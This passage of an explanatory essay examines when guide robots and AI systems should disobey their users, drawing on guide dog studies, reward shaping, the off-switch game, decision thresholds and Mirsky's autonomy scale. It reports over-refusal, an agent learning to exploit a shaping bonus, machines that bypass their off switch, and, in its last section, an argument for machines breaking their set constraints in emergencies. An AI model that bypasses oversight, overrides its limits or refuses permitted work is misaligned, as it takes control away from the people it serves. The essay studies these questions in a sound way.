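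The change depends on the penalty for obeying a harmful command. Without it, the follower would get 0 whether it stopped the handler or let a car hit them. Hornig and Mirsky's first version of the game doesn't have this penalty.

One might defend the +1 as an aid to learning, since a program may learn faster if it gets a reward for each correct refusal. Engineers call such extra rewards reward shaping. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, proved that an extra reward is guaranteed to leave the best strategy unchanged only if it has a particular form. Without discounting, this is

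extra reward = Φ(new state) − Φ(old state)

where Φ, the "potential", is any number the designer assigns to each state. For example, a designer could give a higher Φ to places nearer the pharmacy. Jenner, van Hoof and Gleave (2022), in *Calculus on MDPs*, explain that the extra rewards along a route then depend only on where it starts and ends. Walking in a circle adds nothing, because the gains on the way out cancel the losses on the way back.

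A refusal leaves the pair in the same state, so the formula gives an extra reward of 0. The +1 doesn't match the formula, so it can change the best strategy, as it does in the yard. The same fault appeared earlier with a program learning to ride a simulated bicycle. The program got a bonus for heading towards its destination, and learned to ride in a loop to collect the bonus repeatedly.

Without the +1, the follower has no reason to want a trap, but it also has no reason to avoid one. If the handler says "left" at the first kerb, the follower will still obey, because it would lose 1 by refusing.

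A small penalty for every step would make the follower want the walk to end, but in the yard it would also make the follower better off letting the lorry hit the handler. If the penalty were 0.01 per step, refusing 200 dangerous commands would give the follower a total penalty of 2, while obeying the first would give it only 1.01 and end the game.

Before obeying, a safer follower would check whether the goal would still be reachable afterward. *Moral Rebel Agents* (Muñoz-Avila, Aha and Rizzo, 2026) tested a check of this kind in a simulated rescue vehicle ordered to save one particular person. The vehicle could stop to pick up others on the way, but each person had a deadline. On 1,000 random maps where hazards added no travel time, a program that avoided hazards and stopped whenever doing so raised its score completed its assigned rescue 51 percent of the time. A program that first checked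 whether it could still reach the assigned person in time completed the rescue 81 percent of the time, and also saved more people on average (1.54 against 1.36). The program with the check could make only one extra rescue per mission, so the check may not account for the whole difference.

A guide with the same check would refuse to enter the yard. But it would have to know that the handler was going to the pharmacy, so we would lose the convenience of a follower that attends only to safety. The guide could instead say that the gate locks behind them and let the handler decide. Slavkovik and colleagues argue that a machine should always give reasons for a refusal, and a similar rule for warnings would help here. In the basic game, the follower can communicate with the leader only by obeying or refusing.

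### Perfect perception and a world that stands still

The follower in the game always knows which actions are harmful. If it instead had a 1 percent chance of missing each dangerous command, a handler who gave 100 such commands in the yard would have a 63 percent chance of being hit. Hornig and Mirsky warn that traps are especially dangerous for a follower that makes mistakes.

False refusals would also mislead the leader. With a perfect follower, a refusal proves that the command is harmful, so the leader can rule it out permanently. If a real guide wrongly refused "forward" at the second kerb, a handler who reasoned this way would give up the only safe crossing.

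An uncertain follower would also need different penalties. If preventing harm earned no reward and both mistakes carried a penalty of 1, it would obey unless the chance of harm was above one half, which is far too reckless when crossing a road.

Hornig and Mirsky also assume that the world doesn't change, and suggest dynamic environments for later work. In their game, a command that is harmful now will always be harmful. A kerb with one car approaching and no other route would therefore be a safety trap, although a real handler would only have to wait a few seconds. The opposite mistake is also possible, because a crossing that was safe when the pair set out may have a car on it when they arrive.

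Including the time in each state, so that "first kerb, car approaching" and "first kerb, car gone" were different states, would not be enough to fix this. Under the rules, disobeying leaves the pair in the same state, so time would not advance when the follower refused, and the car would never pass. The rules would also have to let the surroundings change during a refusal. The follower could then learn to wait for the road to clear, which is most of what a guide dog does at a kerb.

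### No experiments yet

Hornig and Mirsky report no experiments. They offer the game as a small test environment for training programs and for studying how far people trust a machine that disobeys them. As of early December 2026, nobody seems to have published an experiment with the game or an extension of it. *Moral Rebel Agents* is from the same workshop, but its simulations don't use the game.

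The problem with the rewards would be easy to test. Researchers could train two followers on the map with the yard, one with the +1 and one without it, and pair each with a simulated handler who tries a different command after every refusal. If the calculations above are right, only the follower with the +1 should learn to refuse "right" at the first kerb.

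## What handlers want, and what guide robots do on the street

Guide dog handlers adjust which commands their dogs should treat as harmful, whereas the rules of the Intelligent Disobedience Game fix this in advance. One woman trained her dog to stop for bumps in the pavement only if they were at least two inches high, while a man wanted his new dog to stop for every crack and tree root. Hwang, Jung and colleagues (2024) interviewed both for *Towards Robotic Companions*, a study of how handlers and dogs share control.

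The team recruited 23 handlers and 5 trainers, all but one of them in the United States. The handlers had a median age of 69 and a median of 21 years' experience with guide dogs. The researchers recorded more than 32 hours of interviews, sorted what people said into themes, and watched seven of the handlers walk familiar routes. This is a good way to learn what handlers do and why, but not how common each habit is, because participants were found partly through other participants. None of them had experience with a guide robot.

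### Who chooses the way

The interviews confirm the division of work that the schools teach, in which the handler directs the route and the dog deals with hazards along it, but they also show that this division shifts over time. One woman just holds the harness while her dog leads her to her office door. Another walks about four miles to her brother's house and hardly needs to give a command after the first block.

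Dogs can also take over at the wrong moment. Two handlers were on their way somewhere else when their dogs led them to a grocery store they often visited, and they had to say "No" firmly. A trainer explained that handlers often don't correct this habit because on other days they do want to go to the store.

Hwang and colleagues conclude that engineers shouldn't simply give the robot control of the route. Three handlers wanted to keep authority over a robot during the walk, and one of them said it might be less useful than a dog if she couldn't easily change its program on the spot. The team adds, citing a 2023 study by Zhang and colleagues, that full autonomy may be a poor choice when a user and robot first start working together.

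In a follow-up paper, *Lessons Learned from Developing a Human-Centered Guide Dog Robot for Mobility Assistance*, Hwang, Suzuki and colleagues (2024) write that blind people accept help with the route only once they strongly trust the helper. The team therefore first built a robot that only avoided obstacles. They now plan one that learns a route by travelling it under supervision and then repeats it, much as a dog does.

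This order of development suits experienced handlers, who can already find their way, better than it suits other people. One handler pointed out that a robot could help blind people whose limited orientation skills prevent them from having a guide dog. These people would need help with the route from the first day. Even one of the three who wanted to keep authority thought it would sometimes be right to type in a destination and go straight there.

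### Trusting a refusal

Several handlers said they had not trusted their dogs at first. One woman had worked with her seventh guide dog for only nine days and would not yet trust her life to it. Some handlers doubted they could ever trust a robot in this way. Hwang and colleagues are more hopeful, because the trust the handlers described came from months of reliable work and not just from affection for an animal.

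Even handlers who trust their dogs sometimes overrule them. On some New York subway platforms, the stairs leave only a narrow path beside the track, which one handler's dog regards as unsafe. She grew up in the city and knows the stations, so she encourages the dog to go on, although her school taught her never to do this.

A trainer described a former client who also relied on her own judgement in a subway. She heard a train at a station with several platforms, believed it was hers, and told her dog to board. There was no train in front of them, and she fell and died. The trainer did not say whether the dog had tried to refuse. The first woman knew the layout of the station, which stays the same from day to day, but this client needed to know whether a train was there at that moment, which her dog was better placed to tell.

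The dogs' judgement has limits too. Another trainer said a dog will stop for a quiet electric car that is close or turning, but will misjudge one approaching from far away or at speed. A robot with long-range sensors could judge such cars better.

Users also disagree about what kind of robot they would want, if any. One woman with 51 years of experience thought handlers might stay with dogs and that robots would appeal to people without dogs. Another expected that at 90 she would find a dog too much and a robot perfect. Some wanted the public to notice the robot, while others preferred something inconspicuous. In a 2022 trial that Hwang and colleagues summarise, blind and low-vision participants preferred a wheeled robot to a four-legged one, which was noisy and moved roughly.

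### A robot that avoids its own handler

*See Spot Guide* (Hata, Trikasemsak and colleagues, 2024) tested Spot, a 32-kilogram four-legged robot made by Boston Dynamics, with 21 people. Only one, a guide dog handler who had helped design the study, was blind. The other 20 were sighted students and staff at a college.

Participants spoke four simple commands into a phone app. "Spot, go forward", for example, made the robot take three steps and stop. They then held a handle while Spot led them along a curved 100-foot route and up and down four steps. Before the stairs, the robot paused and tilted its body to raise or lower the person's hand. Everyone completed the tasks, and most said they trusted the robot. But the researchers had planned the route, and the sighted participants could step round anything the robot missed. The study therefore can't show how much control blind users want, or whether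 they should trust the robot.

Spot's built-in safety limits can make it act against the handler's wishes without benefiting the handler. It keeps about 20 centimetres away from anything near its cameras, including the person holding the handle. If someone drifts into a camera's view, the robot can move erratically to get away from them. The same limit makes Spot stop in a crowd, where a guide dog would push through on command.

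Hata and colleagues list intelligent disobedience as "possible" for Spot, but write that neither Spot nor the other robots used in this kind of research could yet detect and communicate unknown dangers.

### What speech adds

A guide dog can stop, but it can't say why. One man told Hwang and colleagues that dogs "make you figure it out", which handlers do by feeling around with a foot or hand. If they find nothing, they may walk on, and interviewees said this can lead to accidents such as tripping off a kerb or falling into a pool. A robot that said "kerb" or "water" could prevent such accidents.

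Among many other things, handlers wanted to know the colour of the traffic light, whether a bus was the right one, and where the free seats were. Only seven of the 17 handlers asked about seats were confident that they and their dog could find an empty one, and most had at some point sat down on a seat that was already taken. But one man who had tried an electronic travel aid in a city warned that too much information distracts people who are relying on their hearing.

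Speech also takes time. At 2.5 words a second, "I stopped because a car is turning across your path" takes four seconds. In the earlier crossing example, the turning car took just as long to arrive. The robot therefore has to refuse first and explain afterwards, or use one or two words, such as "car, right".

Hayamizu and colleagues tested how much a robot should say on an ordinary walk. Seven legally blind people aged 40 to 68, two of whom had worked with guide dogs, each walked to a conference room three times with a four-legged robot. On one walk the robot talked only before setting off. On another it described the surroundings on the way, such as a corridor or a door. On a third it also described the plan beforehand, including the travel time and the number of doors. After each walk, participants rated statements from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree).

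| Statement | Little speech | Surroundings | Surroundings and plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| The language interface is useful | 4.33 | 4.67 | 4.83 |
| The robot is helpful compared with other tools | 3.50 | 4.00 | 4.33 |
| The robot can guide me safely | 4.00 | 4.00 | 3.83 |
| I can easily communicate with the robot | 4.33 | 4.00 | 4.50 |
| I would prefer a guide dog for this task | 3.17 | 3.17 | 3.67 |

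The averages fit six raters, not seven, probably because the researchers excluded one participant who did not meet the vision requirement. The safety rating fell because one person scored it one point lower, and the rise in the usefulness rating totals three points across the group. These results are encouraging for speech but far from conclusive.

The statement in the last row is worded so that agreeing with it means preferring a real dog to the robot, but Hayamizu and colleagues read the higher score as a preference for the talking robot. Unless they reversed the scores before averaging them, participants, most of whom had never used a guide dog, leaned further towards a dog when the robot talked most.

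The team also tested the conversation in simulation, with the language model GPT-4 playing the user. The system identified the right destination for 94.8 percent of 77 requests. In a separate test with three requests, the average walk fell from 73 to 55 metres when the system told the simulated user how far away each option was, but the conversation took about 12 seconds longer. The shorter route saves about a minute at the researchers' assumed walking speed of 0.3 metres per second. At 1.3 metres per second it saves about 14 seconds, so the longer conversation would cancel out nearly all the time saved.

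None of this tests the use of speech to explain a refusal. The robot spoke when it entered a new area or after a long silence, not to explain why it had disobeyed. If a user asked for a place it didn't know, it could refuse by saying that it could only help with nearby locations, but ignoring that refusal would not put the user in danger.

### Coaching the user

A clear signal helps only if the handler responds correctly. In *CANINE*, Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026) interviewed an expert coach who said that learners often understand a guide robot's signal but fail to make the right movement. For example, a handler might know that a stop means danger and still take another half-step.

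CANINE is a program that coaches people to walk through a doorway with a four-legged robot. It divides the task into reaching the door, opening it and going in, and gives the learner more practice at whichever part they do worst. A camera on the learner's chest takes a picture every half second. AI models take about 20 seconds to turn the pictures into a timeline, infer the likely cause of any mistake and generate advice, such as standing closer to the door before reaching for the handle. The learner hears the advice only after the attempt, partly to avoid distracting them while they are moving.

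In the main trial, ten blindfolded sighted people trained with CANINE and ten received general instructions. Both groups had about 11 minutes of training. Afterwards, the CANINE group took an average of 11.1 seconds to open the door and 11.4 seconds to go in, compared with 14.5 and 14.4 seconds for the other group. The groups did not differ significantly in reaching the door, which mostly meant following the robot.

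A totally blind 70-year-old man also tried CANINE and cut his time for opening the door from 22.4 to 9.1 seconds. He wanted to pause, replay and skip the advice, and to get signals he could feel as well as hear. A human expert later coached the ten blindfolded people who had used CANINE. Seven of them preferred the human, who could adjust their posture and correct them as they moved.

Yu and colleagues measured success by speed, which is reasonable for a doorway but poor for a kerb. A useful extension would have the robot refuse a command during practice and coach the learner on what to do next. Guide dog schools already do this in class with staged traffic checks.

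### Four robots in late 2026

In 2024, Hwang and colleagues wrote that nobody had deployed a mobile guide robot for blind people, despite decades of research. By December 2026, robots were guiding people in Suzhou, and other Chinese companies were running trials and demonstrations. Reports about these robots rarely mention intelligent disobedience, the problem that led Kuusisto's engineer to drop the idea of a robot guide dog.

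Xiaosu comes from a startup launched by a research institute in Suzhou. When a reporter asked it to go to a school's lecture hall, it replied that it had planned a route and that there were steps five metres ahead, according to Science and Technology Daily's *走路稳 会说话 能绕障* (2026). The article describes the robot as suited to closed and semi-closed places, such as campuses, shopping centres and residential compounds.

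Xiaosu tells its user to wait at a red light, but neither this article nor Xinhua's describes what it does if the user orders it to cross anyway. It weighs less than 15 kilograms so that users can carry it, but at that weight it would have trouble holding anyone back. The common guide dog breeds weigh about 27 to 40 kilograms, according to Hata and colleagues. Hwang and colleagues want a guide robot to be portable but also heavy enough to halt its handler, and Xiaosu's designers seem to have put portability first.

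Tutu, a guide robot from Alibaba's mapping service Amap, comes closest to a physical override. Blindfolded visitors to a Beijing robot show in August 2026 followed it over ramps and steps while holding a rod on its back. The rod pulls backwards to brake at a moment of danger, according to *直击2026WRC* (2026), a report by the Chinese financial news agency 财联社. This pull could stop a handler who is already walking. *BUDD-e* (Li, Farina and colleagues, 2025) describes a wheeled robot, tested with visually impaired volunteers in a Milan hospital, that keeps a constant pull on an elastic tether. The tether can show people which way to go, but it can't hold them back.

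The report on Tutu does not say whether the rod also brakes when the user has ordered the robot forward. Amap promotes Tutu as fully autonomous, so users may seldom give such an order. If a user names a destination and the robot decides when to cross, the user gives no "forward" command at the kerb for the robot to refuse. As with MELDOG's automatic mode, this removes one source of dangerous commands, but it also removes the handler's own judgement of the traffic, which guide dog schools treat as the main protection. Tutu could keep that protection by asking the handler to confirm each crossing, and could still refuse if a car came.

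Most public reports of Tutu working as a guide come from events, including a half-marathon in April. In October, *巡检、取证、派工单* (2026), an article from the Chinese technology outlet 智东西, described Tutu working on Alibaba's Hangzhou campus, but mainly as a patrol robot.

Milo, a modified Unitree Go2 from the Canadian institute Mila, runs without a ready-made map. The filter described earlier should stop it if the user orders it into a wall, but it is unclear what Milo would do if ordered in front of a car that was still some distance away. Outside researchers could test this, because Milo's hardware design, simulator and trained policies are public.

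Xiaoyuan climbs stairs on its legs and rolls over flat ground on wheels, which keep it quiet so that users can listen to their surroundings. Its maker belongs to a research institute of a Chinese state arms manufacturer, according to *能上楼梯、会避树枝* (2026), a report in the Hangzhou newspaper 都市快报. One Hangzhou district has opened roads, shopping areas and parks for testing, and the company told the reporters, Shen and Zhang, that it was also testing the robot in subway stations. Their report does not cover what Xiaoyuan does when the user orders it towards a hazard, which is the most important thing to know on a subway platform.

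### What 96 percent means on a walk

Xiaoyuan's outdoor avoidance rate of 96 percent looks even less impressive on a longer walk than the one considered earlier. Neither report specifies whether the rate is per obstacle or per walk, or what counts as a failure. If it is per obstacle and failures are independent, the robot has about a 13 percent chance (0.96⁵⁰) of avoiding all the obstacles on a walk with 50 of them, and it fails twice per walk on average. At the 99 percent that the company gives for indoor use, the chance is about 60 percent. To have a 95 percent chance of avoiding all 50, the robot would need an avoidance rate of about 99.9 percent.

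Real failures probably aren't independent. If Xiaoyuan mostly misses one kind of thin branch, a user could walk for weeks without trouble and then have several collisions on a street lined with those trees. The chance of a walk without failures would then be higher than 13 percent on average, but much lower on that street. Severity also matters, and brushing against a hedge might be counted the same as stepping in front of a bicycle.

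Guide dogs also make mistakes at some of the same tasks. Only two of 17 handlers told Hwang and colleagues that they were confident of avoiding overhead obstacles with their dogs, and most of the others had walked into branches, signs, scaffolding or truck mirrors. Xiaoyuan could therefore help people a great deal by detecting such obstacles, even at a rate of 96 percent, though that rate would be unacceptable for moving cars.

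An avoidance rate also doesn't measure refusals. A robot could steer round every obstacle on a test course and still step off a kerb when told to, or it could avoid every obstacle by refusing to move.

China is still writing standards for robot dogs on public streets, with Amap and the national disabled persons' federation taking part, according to China Business Journal's *机器狗上路还有多远？* (2026). The standards could require a version of the guide dogs' traffic check, in which a tester orders the robot forward as a car approaches, then repeats the order. A reliable result would take about 300 checks. That would be too many to expect of most dogs, but a manufacturer could test a robot that many times in a few days, with a dummy on the handle, and repeat the tests after each software update.

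## When a subordinate should override

A tester can order a guide robot forward as a car approaches and count how often it refuses, but to score the results, the tester has to know when it should refuse. Almost everyone agrees that a guide dog should refuse to step off the kerb in front of a car, so that case is a good place to look for the conditions that justify disobedience.

### Why the dog is right

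The argument for the dog's refusal has six premises:

1. The subordinate perceives something that the principal cannot.
2. The principal would not want the outcome.
3. The harm is grave.
4. There is no time to explain.
5. The response is the mildest one that works.
6. The subordinate is reliable enough.

If all six are true, the handler has little to complain about. But each of them can fail, and some need tightening.

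A subordinate should override only when it perceives something its principal can't and the principal has no knowledge that would change the decision. The New York handler whose dog balked at a narrow subway platform could not see the edge, but she knew from experience that people could get past.

A handler may also be willing to accept a danger. Suppose she hears a child fall in the road and steps off the kerb to pull him back, while the dog sees a van she hasn't heard. She doesn't want to be hit, but she might go even if she knew about the van. Similarly, the care-home resident who wanted a cigarette probably knew the risk.

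How serious the harm must be to justify a refusal depends on how bad the refusal would be for the handler. Suppose the dog sees a puddle that the handler doesn't, and she would rather stay dry. The other premises can all hold, but if she is late for a train, she would much rather get her feet wet than have the dog stop.

A guide dog can't explain a hazard to its handler, however much time there is. A robot that detects a closed pavement 50 metres ahead can tell the handler and let her choose. At a kerb, where there may be no time to explain first, refusing to proceed often gives the robot time to explain.

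A robot that yanks a stationary handler backwards might break her wrist when it could have kept her just as safe by standing still. But standing still was not enough to protect the man who drifted off the Tokyo platform.

Reliability is the hardest premise for the subordinate to check. A robot whose camera mistakes shadows for cars will find that the other five premises hold, because its camera has detected a car. Someone else has to test the robot beforehand, as guide dog schools test their dogs.

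### Mill's bridge

The philosopher John Stuart Mill discussed a similar case in *On Liberty* (1859). A man is about to cross a bridge known to be unsafe, and there is no time to warn him. Mill thought that anyone could seize him and turn him back without really infringing his liberty, because liberty means doing what one wants, and the man does not want to fall into the river.

Mill then added that if harm is possible but not certain, only the man himself can judge whether he has a good enough reason to take the risk. Others should warn him but not stop him by force, unless he is a child, delirious, or too excited or absorbed to think properly. This restriction makes it harder to justify a guide dog's override at a kerb, where harm is usually not certain because the driver may brake.

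A dog's refusal is closer to a warning than to force, though, because the dog only stands still and the handler can still let go of the harness and cross alone. Mill's restriction is a more serious problem for a robot that drags its handler back from the road. That is the kind of force Mill allowed at the bridge, so the robot should need something nearer to the certainty he required.

Mill also thought the law could require sellers to label poisons, because a buyer "cannot wish not to know" that the thing is poisonous. By the same reasoning, a robot does not infringe its handler's liberty by warning her about a car.

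Philosophers now use the bridge to separate two views of paternalism, which means interfering with people for their own good. In the version in *Paternalism* (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy), the man speaks only Japanese and nobody there can warn him. A soft paternalist would hold him back to find out whether he knows about the bridge, and let him go if he knows and still wants to cross. A hard paternalist would sometimes stop him even then. Arneson (1998) writes in *Paternalism* that, on the soft view, interference is justifiable only when the person's choice was not substantially voluntary.

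The dog's refusal fits soft paternalism, except that the dog can't find out what its handler knows. A robot could find out by stopping, saying "car, right", and listening to the answer. If the handler replies that the car is the taxi she ordered, pulling in for her, she has added something relevant. If she only repeats "hop up", the robot should stay where it is, because she has told it nothing new about the car.

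One standard objection to hard paternalism is that people are the best judges of their own good, which the legal scholar Thaddeus Pope calls the argument from paternalistic distance. This objection has little force at the kerb, because the handler's safety depends on where the car is, and she is not the best judge of that, even though she knows best how much she wants to cross.

The dog's refusal may not be paternalism, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy defines as interference without the person's consent. A handler who trains with a guide dog school learns that the dog will refuse, practises following it, and still chooses to take it home. She has agreed in advance to refusals she may dislike at the time, including some where Mill would have allowed only a warning. This defence applies to a robot that a care home has bought for its residents only if the residents have agreed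 to the robot too.

### How likely does the harm have to be?

The guide rarely knows for certain that obeying would hurt the handler, so it needs a rule for acting on a probability. Let p be the probability of harm if it obeys, H the cost of that harm, and C the cost of a false refusal. The possible costs are:

| | The danger is real | The command is safe |
|---|---|---|
| Obey | H | 0 |
| Refuse | 0 | C |

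Obeying has an expected cost of pH, and refusing has an expected cost of (1 − p)C. The guide should refuse when

pH > (1 − p)C

which rearranges to

p > C / (C + H)

If the harm is a thousand times as bad as a false refusal, the threshold is 1/1,001, or about 0.1 percent. For the puddle, where getting wet might be only twice as bad as stopping, it is 1/3.

A ratio of a thousand is low for a road crossing. If a false refusal delays the handler by 30 seconds, a thousand of them add up to about eight hours, and most people would give up far more time than that to avoid being hit by a car. At a ratio of a million, the guide would refuse whenever it judged the chance of a collision to be above one in a million. No present guide could be that sure of a safe crossing with traffic in view, so its handler might wait at the kerb indefinitely, as in a safety trap.

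The threshold also depends on the response. If pulling a moving handler backwards without good reason is 50 times as bad as making her wait, because she may fall, the threshold for pulling is 50/1,050, or about 5 percent. This agrees with Mill's view that force needs a stronger justification than a warning. A spoken word does almost no harm, so a robot could say "car" at a much lower probability, though the word only helps if the handler acts on it.

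This rule also means that a guide should obey only if it reliably detects cars. In an earlier example, the handler said "forward" at the wrong moment once in 100 crossings, and the dog missed the car in one of every ten such cases. When that dog sees no car, the chance that there is one is still about 0.1 percent, right at the threshold. A guide that missed more cars should refuse every crossing under this rule.

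The formula doesn't specify who chooses H and C. These values should reflect what matters to the handler, and handlers differ, as they do about how large a bump their dogs should stop for. Designers who set one ratio for everyone make that choice for the handlers.

### When the handler stops listening

With a threshold of 0.1 percent, a guide that refuses at exactly that level of risk will be wrong roughly 999 times in 1,000. Under the rule, this is acceptable because each correct refusal is so valuable. But the rule assigns a fixed harm to each false refusal, although each one may also make the handler less likely to heed the next refusal.

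To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose a handler makes 10,000 crossings, or ten a day for a little under three years. At 8,990 of them there is no danger. At 1,000, the guide detects something ambiguous, and the chance of a collision is 0.5 percent. At the other ten, a car is plainly coming, and the chance is 90 percent.

| | Refuses above 0.1% | Refuses only when a car is plainly coming |
|---|---|---|
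| Refusals | 1,010 | 10 |
| False refusals | 996 | 1 |
| Collisions prevented if the handler always waits | 14 | 9 |
| Collisions prevented if the handler waits half the time | 7 | 4.5 |

If the handler always heeds refusals, the cautious guide is better. It prevents five more collisions, which together are as bad as 5,000 false refusals, and adds only 995 false refusals. But its handler gets about one refusal a day, and only one in 72 is justified, so she may go ten weeks without a justified one. If she comes to heed only half of them, the cautious guide prevents seven collisions, while the other guide, whose handler has good reason to trust it, still prevents nine. To prevent more collisions than the other guide, the cautious guide needs a handler who heeds it at least 64 percent of the time.

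Mirsky also warns that disobedience that goes against a person's intuition may erode trust even when it turns out well. She cites work by Robinette and colleagues in which people's trust in a robot depended heavily on how consistently it seemed to perform. With a dog, the damage can go further, because a handler who ignores its refusals also teaches it to stop refusing.

Designers could raise C to include the lost trust, which raises the threshold, but it would be better to make the robot's interventions in ambiguous cases less disruptive. The robot could pause for a second to look again, or say "checking", and save a firm refusal for a car it has clearly identified. It should also be ready to give its reason. Mirsky cites a study by Vered and colleagues in which operators trusted a system more, and performed better, when they could ask for information as needed than when they got a fixed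 sequence of explanations.

### Handing the decision back

The threshold rule compares obeying with refusing and leaves out the option of asking the person to decide. In *The Off-Switch Game*, Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016) studied when a robot should ask. Their robot can act at once, switch itself off, or propose the action and wait for the person to allow it or switch the robot off. Acting at once stands for any way of bypassing human control, such as disabling the off switch.

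In the model, the robot aims to do whatever is best for the person but is unsure what that is, the person knows, and asking her has no downside. Under these assumptions, the robot never does better by bypassing a rational person. If the action might be either good or bad for her, the robot does strictly better by waiting for her decision.

Suppose a robot estimates that an action has a 60 percent chance of being worth +1 to its user and a 40 percent chance of being worth −1. Acting at once is worth 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.2 on average. If the robot waits for her decision, she allows the action when it is good and stops it when it is bad, so waiting is worth 0.6 on average.

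People also make mistakes. If the person chooses wrongly with probability e, waiting is worth 0.6 − e, which is better than acting as long as e is below 40 percent, the robot's own chance of being wrong if it acts. In this simple case, then, the robot should defer to anyone who is wrong less often than it is. In Hadfield-Menell and colleagues' version, people mostly err when little is at stake, but the decision still depends on the balance between the robot's uncertainty and the person's mistakes.

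Their example of someone who should not have the switch is a toddler riding alone in a self-driving car. They add that the argument clearly would not apply to an adult with a physical disability, because the toddler's problem is limited reasoning. A blind handler reasons as well as anyone and is only missing information about the road, so the toddler is a poor comparison.

According to *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017), a robot that is too unsure of what the person wants will defer so often that it is too inefficient to be useful. A guide that asked "are you sure?" at every kerb would have this problem. But *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) proves that if the person is not fully rational, only an uncertain robot will leave its off switch alone.

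### Learning from orders

In the off-switch game, the robot proposes an action and the person can veto it, whereas at a kerb the handler gives the order and the guide dog can refuse. Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2017), in *Should Robots be Obedient?*, analysed a model closer to the guide dog's situation, in which a person gives orders and a robot decides whether to follow them. They share a goal, but only the person knows what it is. The robot learns about it from her orders, which are sometimes mistaken, though bad mistakes are rarer than small ones.

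Milli and colleagues proved that the best possible robot obeys every order only if the person never gives a wrong one. Otherwise, a robot that works out what the person wants and acts on it does better than one that obeys blindly. The more mistakes the person makes, the more the robot can eventually gain by not simply obeying, but it also learns more slowly because the orders are worse evidence of what the person wants.

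This result assumes that the robot has the right model of the person. In simulations, robots whose models left out some of what the person cared about disobeyed too often, and could do worse than a blindly obedient robot. Robots whose models included irrelevant factors were more obedient than necessary, but still did better than blindly obedient ones. Milli and colleagues therefore recommend that designers err on the side of obedience for now.

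In one proposed test, the robot obeys for an initial period, ten orders in the simulations, and checks how often its model can explain an order. If the model often can't, it is probably missing something, and the robot should go on obeying. A guide robot could use this test to learn which routes or walking speeds its handler likes, but not to decide when to cross at a kerb, where obeying any of the ten orders might be fatal.

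The advice to err towards obedience is compatible with the threshold rule, which favours refusing at the slightest risk, because the two apply to different kinds of ignorance. Milli and colleagues model a robot that is unsure what a person wants, although the person knows. At the kerb, the robot knows where the cars are and the handler is unsure. A guide robot should therefore generally defer to the handler about where to go, but refuse commands that traffic makes unsafe.

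Mistakes caused by blindness also differ from those in the model because they can be systematic. A handler who can't hear electric cars will mistakenly order the robot forward every time one comes. A robot that learned her preferences only from her orders could take these orders as evidence that she doesn't mind walking in front of electric cars. Its designers can avoid this by making her safety a fixed objective, so that the robot doesn't have to learn it.

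### When each side knows something different

Garber and colleagues changed the off-switch game so that the person and the machine each see only part of the situation. They kept the other main assumptions, which are that the two share the same aims, the person is rational, asking questions carries no penalty, and the game lasts one round.

A machine can always leave the decision to a person who has all the information it has, and it never needs to consult her if it has all of her information. When each has information the other lacks, the best arrangement can have the machine consult her in some situations and act alone in others, even though she is perfectly rational.

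In their main example, a person wants an AI assistant to delete some files. Her computer runs version 1.0 or 2.0 of an operating system, and only she knows which. The AI has code that works properly on only one version, and only the AI knows which. All four combinations are equally likely, and running the code has these payoffs:

| Her version | Code for 1.0 | Code for 2.0 |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | +3 | −5 |
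| 2.0 | −1 | +5 |

If the AI always asks before running code, the user's best policy is to approve only when she has version 2.0, which gives an average payoff of (−1 + 5)/4 = 1. The average rises to (3 − 1 + 5)/4 = 1.75 if the AI runs the 1.0 code without asking, since the worst result is −1, and asks only about the 2.0 code, which could crash her computer.

The AI now asks only about the 2.0 code, so she can tell from being asked which code it has, and this accounts for part of the gain. Similarly, a guide dog's handler learns a lot from a stop if the dog stops only for real hazards, but very little if it also stops for pigeons.

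Giving a person more information can make a machine defer to her less. In a variant with three versions of the operating system, the machine asked her less often when she knew more precisely which version she had, because the two could then use a better joint strategy. Letting the machine communicate more can also make it defer less if its messages are still limited. But if it can tell her everything it has observed, it can always leave the decision to her.

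This supports the premise about time to explain. If a guide robot could tell the handler the car's position and speed before she had to move, it could no longer justify deciding for her on the grounds that it had more information. "Car, right" doesn't tell her enough to work out whether she has time to cross. Until the robot can tell her more, it has relevant information that she lacks.

The handler may also know things the robot doesn't, such as that the car is her taxi. When each knows something the other doesn't, no general result establishes which of them should have the final say. Garber and colleagues also caution that the payoffs in such a game may not capture everything a person cares about. A handler might value making her own decisions even when the robot would make slightly better ones.

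### Mirsky's scale

None of these models distinguishes a machine that stands still from one that breaks through a fence. Mirsky's scale of autonomy covers both and includes examples of disobedience at different levels.

| Level | What the machine may do | Example of disobedience |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Follow a fixed routine | None; a factory arm that stops because of a faulty motor only seems to disobey |
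| 1 | Support what a person is doing | A grammar checker corrects a critical error in a legal document after the user has dismissed the correction |
| 2 | Act alone on well-defined parts of a task | A guide dog refuses to cross a road |
| 3 | Act alone in some conditions | A surgical robot pauses a human operator's suturing when it detects unexpected bleeding |
| 4 | Act alone all the time, within constraints | A warehouse robot breaks through its fence to carry explosives away from a fire |
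| 5 | Act alone in all conditions | A farm-management system switches to a crop outside its original mission |

The scale is useful for separating refusal (level 2) from taking control (level 3), but less useful for measuring how serious the disobedience is. The grammar checker is at level 1, where the user is supposed to have the final say about corrections, yet it changes the document against the user's decision, while the dog at level 2 only stands still.

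Mirsky proposes three limits for early work on disobedient machines. First, researchers should assume that the machine and its human teammates have fully aligned objectives, and that the machine has a lasting mission. Second, they should clearly define the boundaries within which it may act alone, and study it first in controlled settings. Third, human designers should keep ultimate control.

She uses "ultimate control" to mean that people decide in advance when the machine may act. A surgical robot might act alone in an emergency, but its developers would set the thresholds, within the regulations. This kind of control doesn't give the user a veto when the machine disobeys. A guide dog is under the same sort of control, since the school decides which hazards should make it refuse a command.

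The limits fit levels 2 and 3 well, but not levels 4 and 5. At level 5, disobedience means rejecting the mission that the limits assume. At level 4, it means crossing a boundary that somebody has set. When the warehouse robot breaks the fence in a fire, it is following its instructions if the designers wrote an exception for fires, but otherwise it has gone outside its defined boundaries. Mirsky presents the higher levels as forms disobedience could take, and recommends starting with fully cooperative settings such as guide robots.

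### From refusing to breaking a constraint

The best argument for level 4 is that nobody can foresee every emergency. The people who fenced in the warehouse robot wanted to prevent accidents, and they would presumably be horrified if it left explosives to burn because of the fence. Mirsky also gives the example of a self-driving car that breaks its speed limit when a passenger has a medical crisis. As with Mill's bridge, the machine would be doing what the people in charge would want if they knew the facts.

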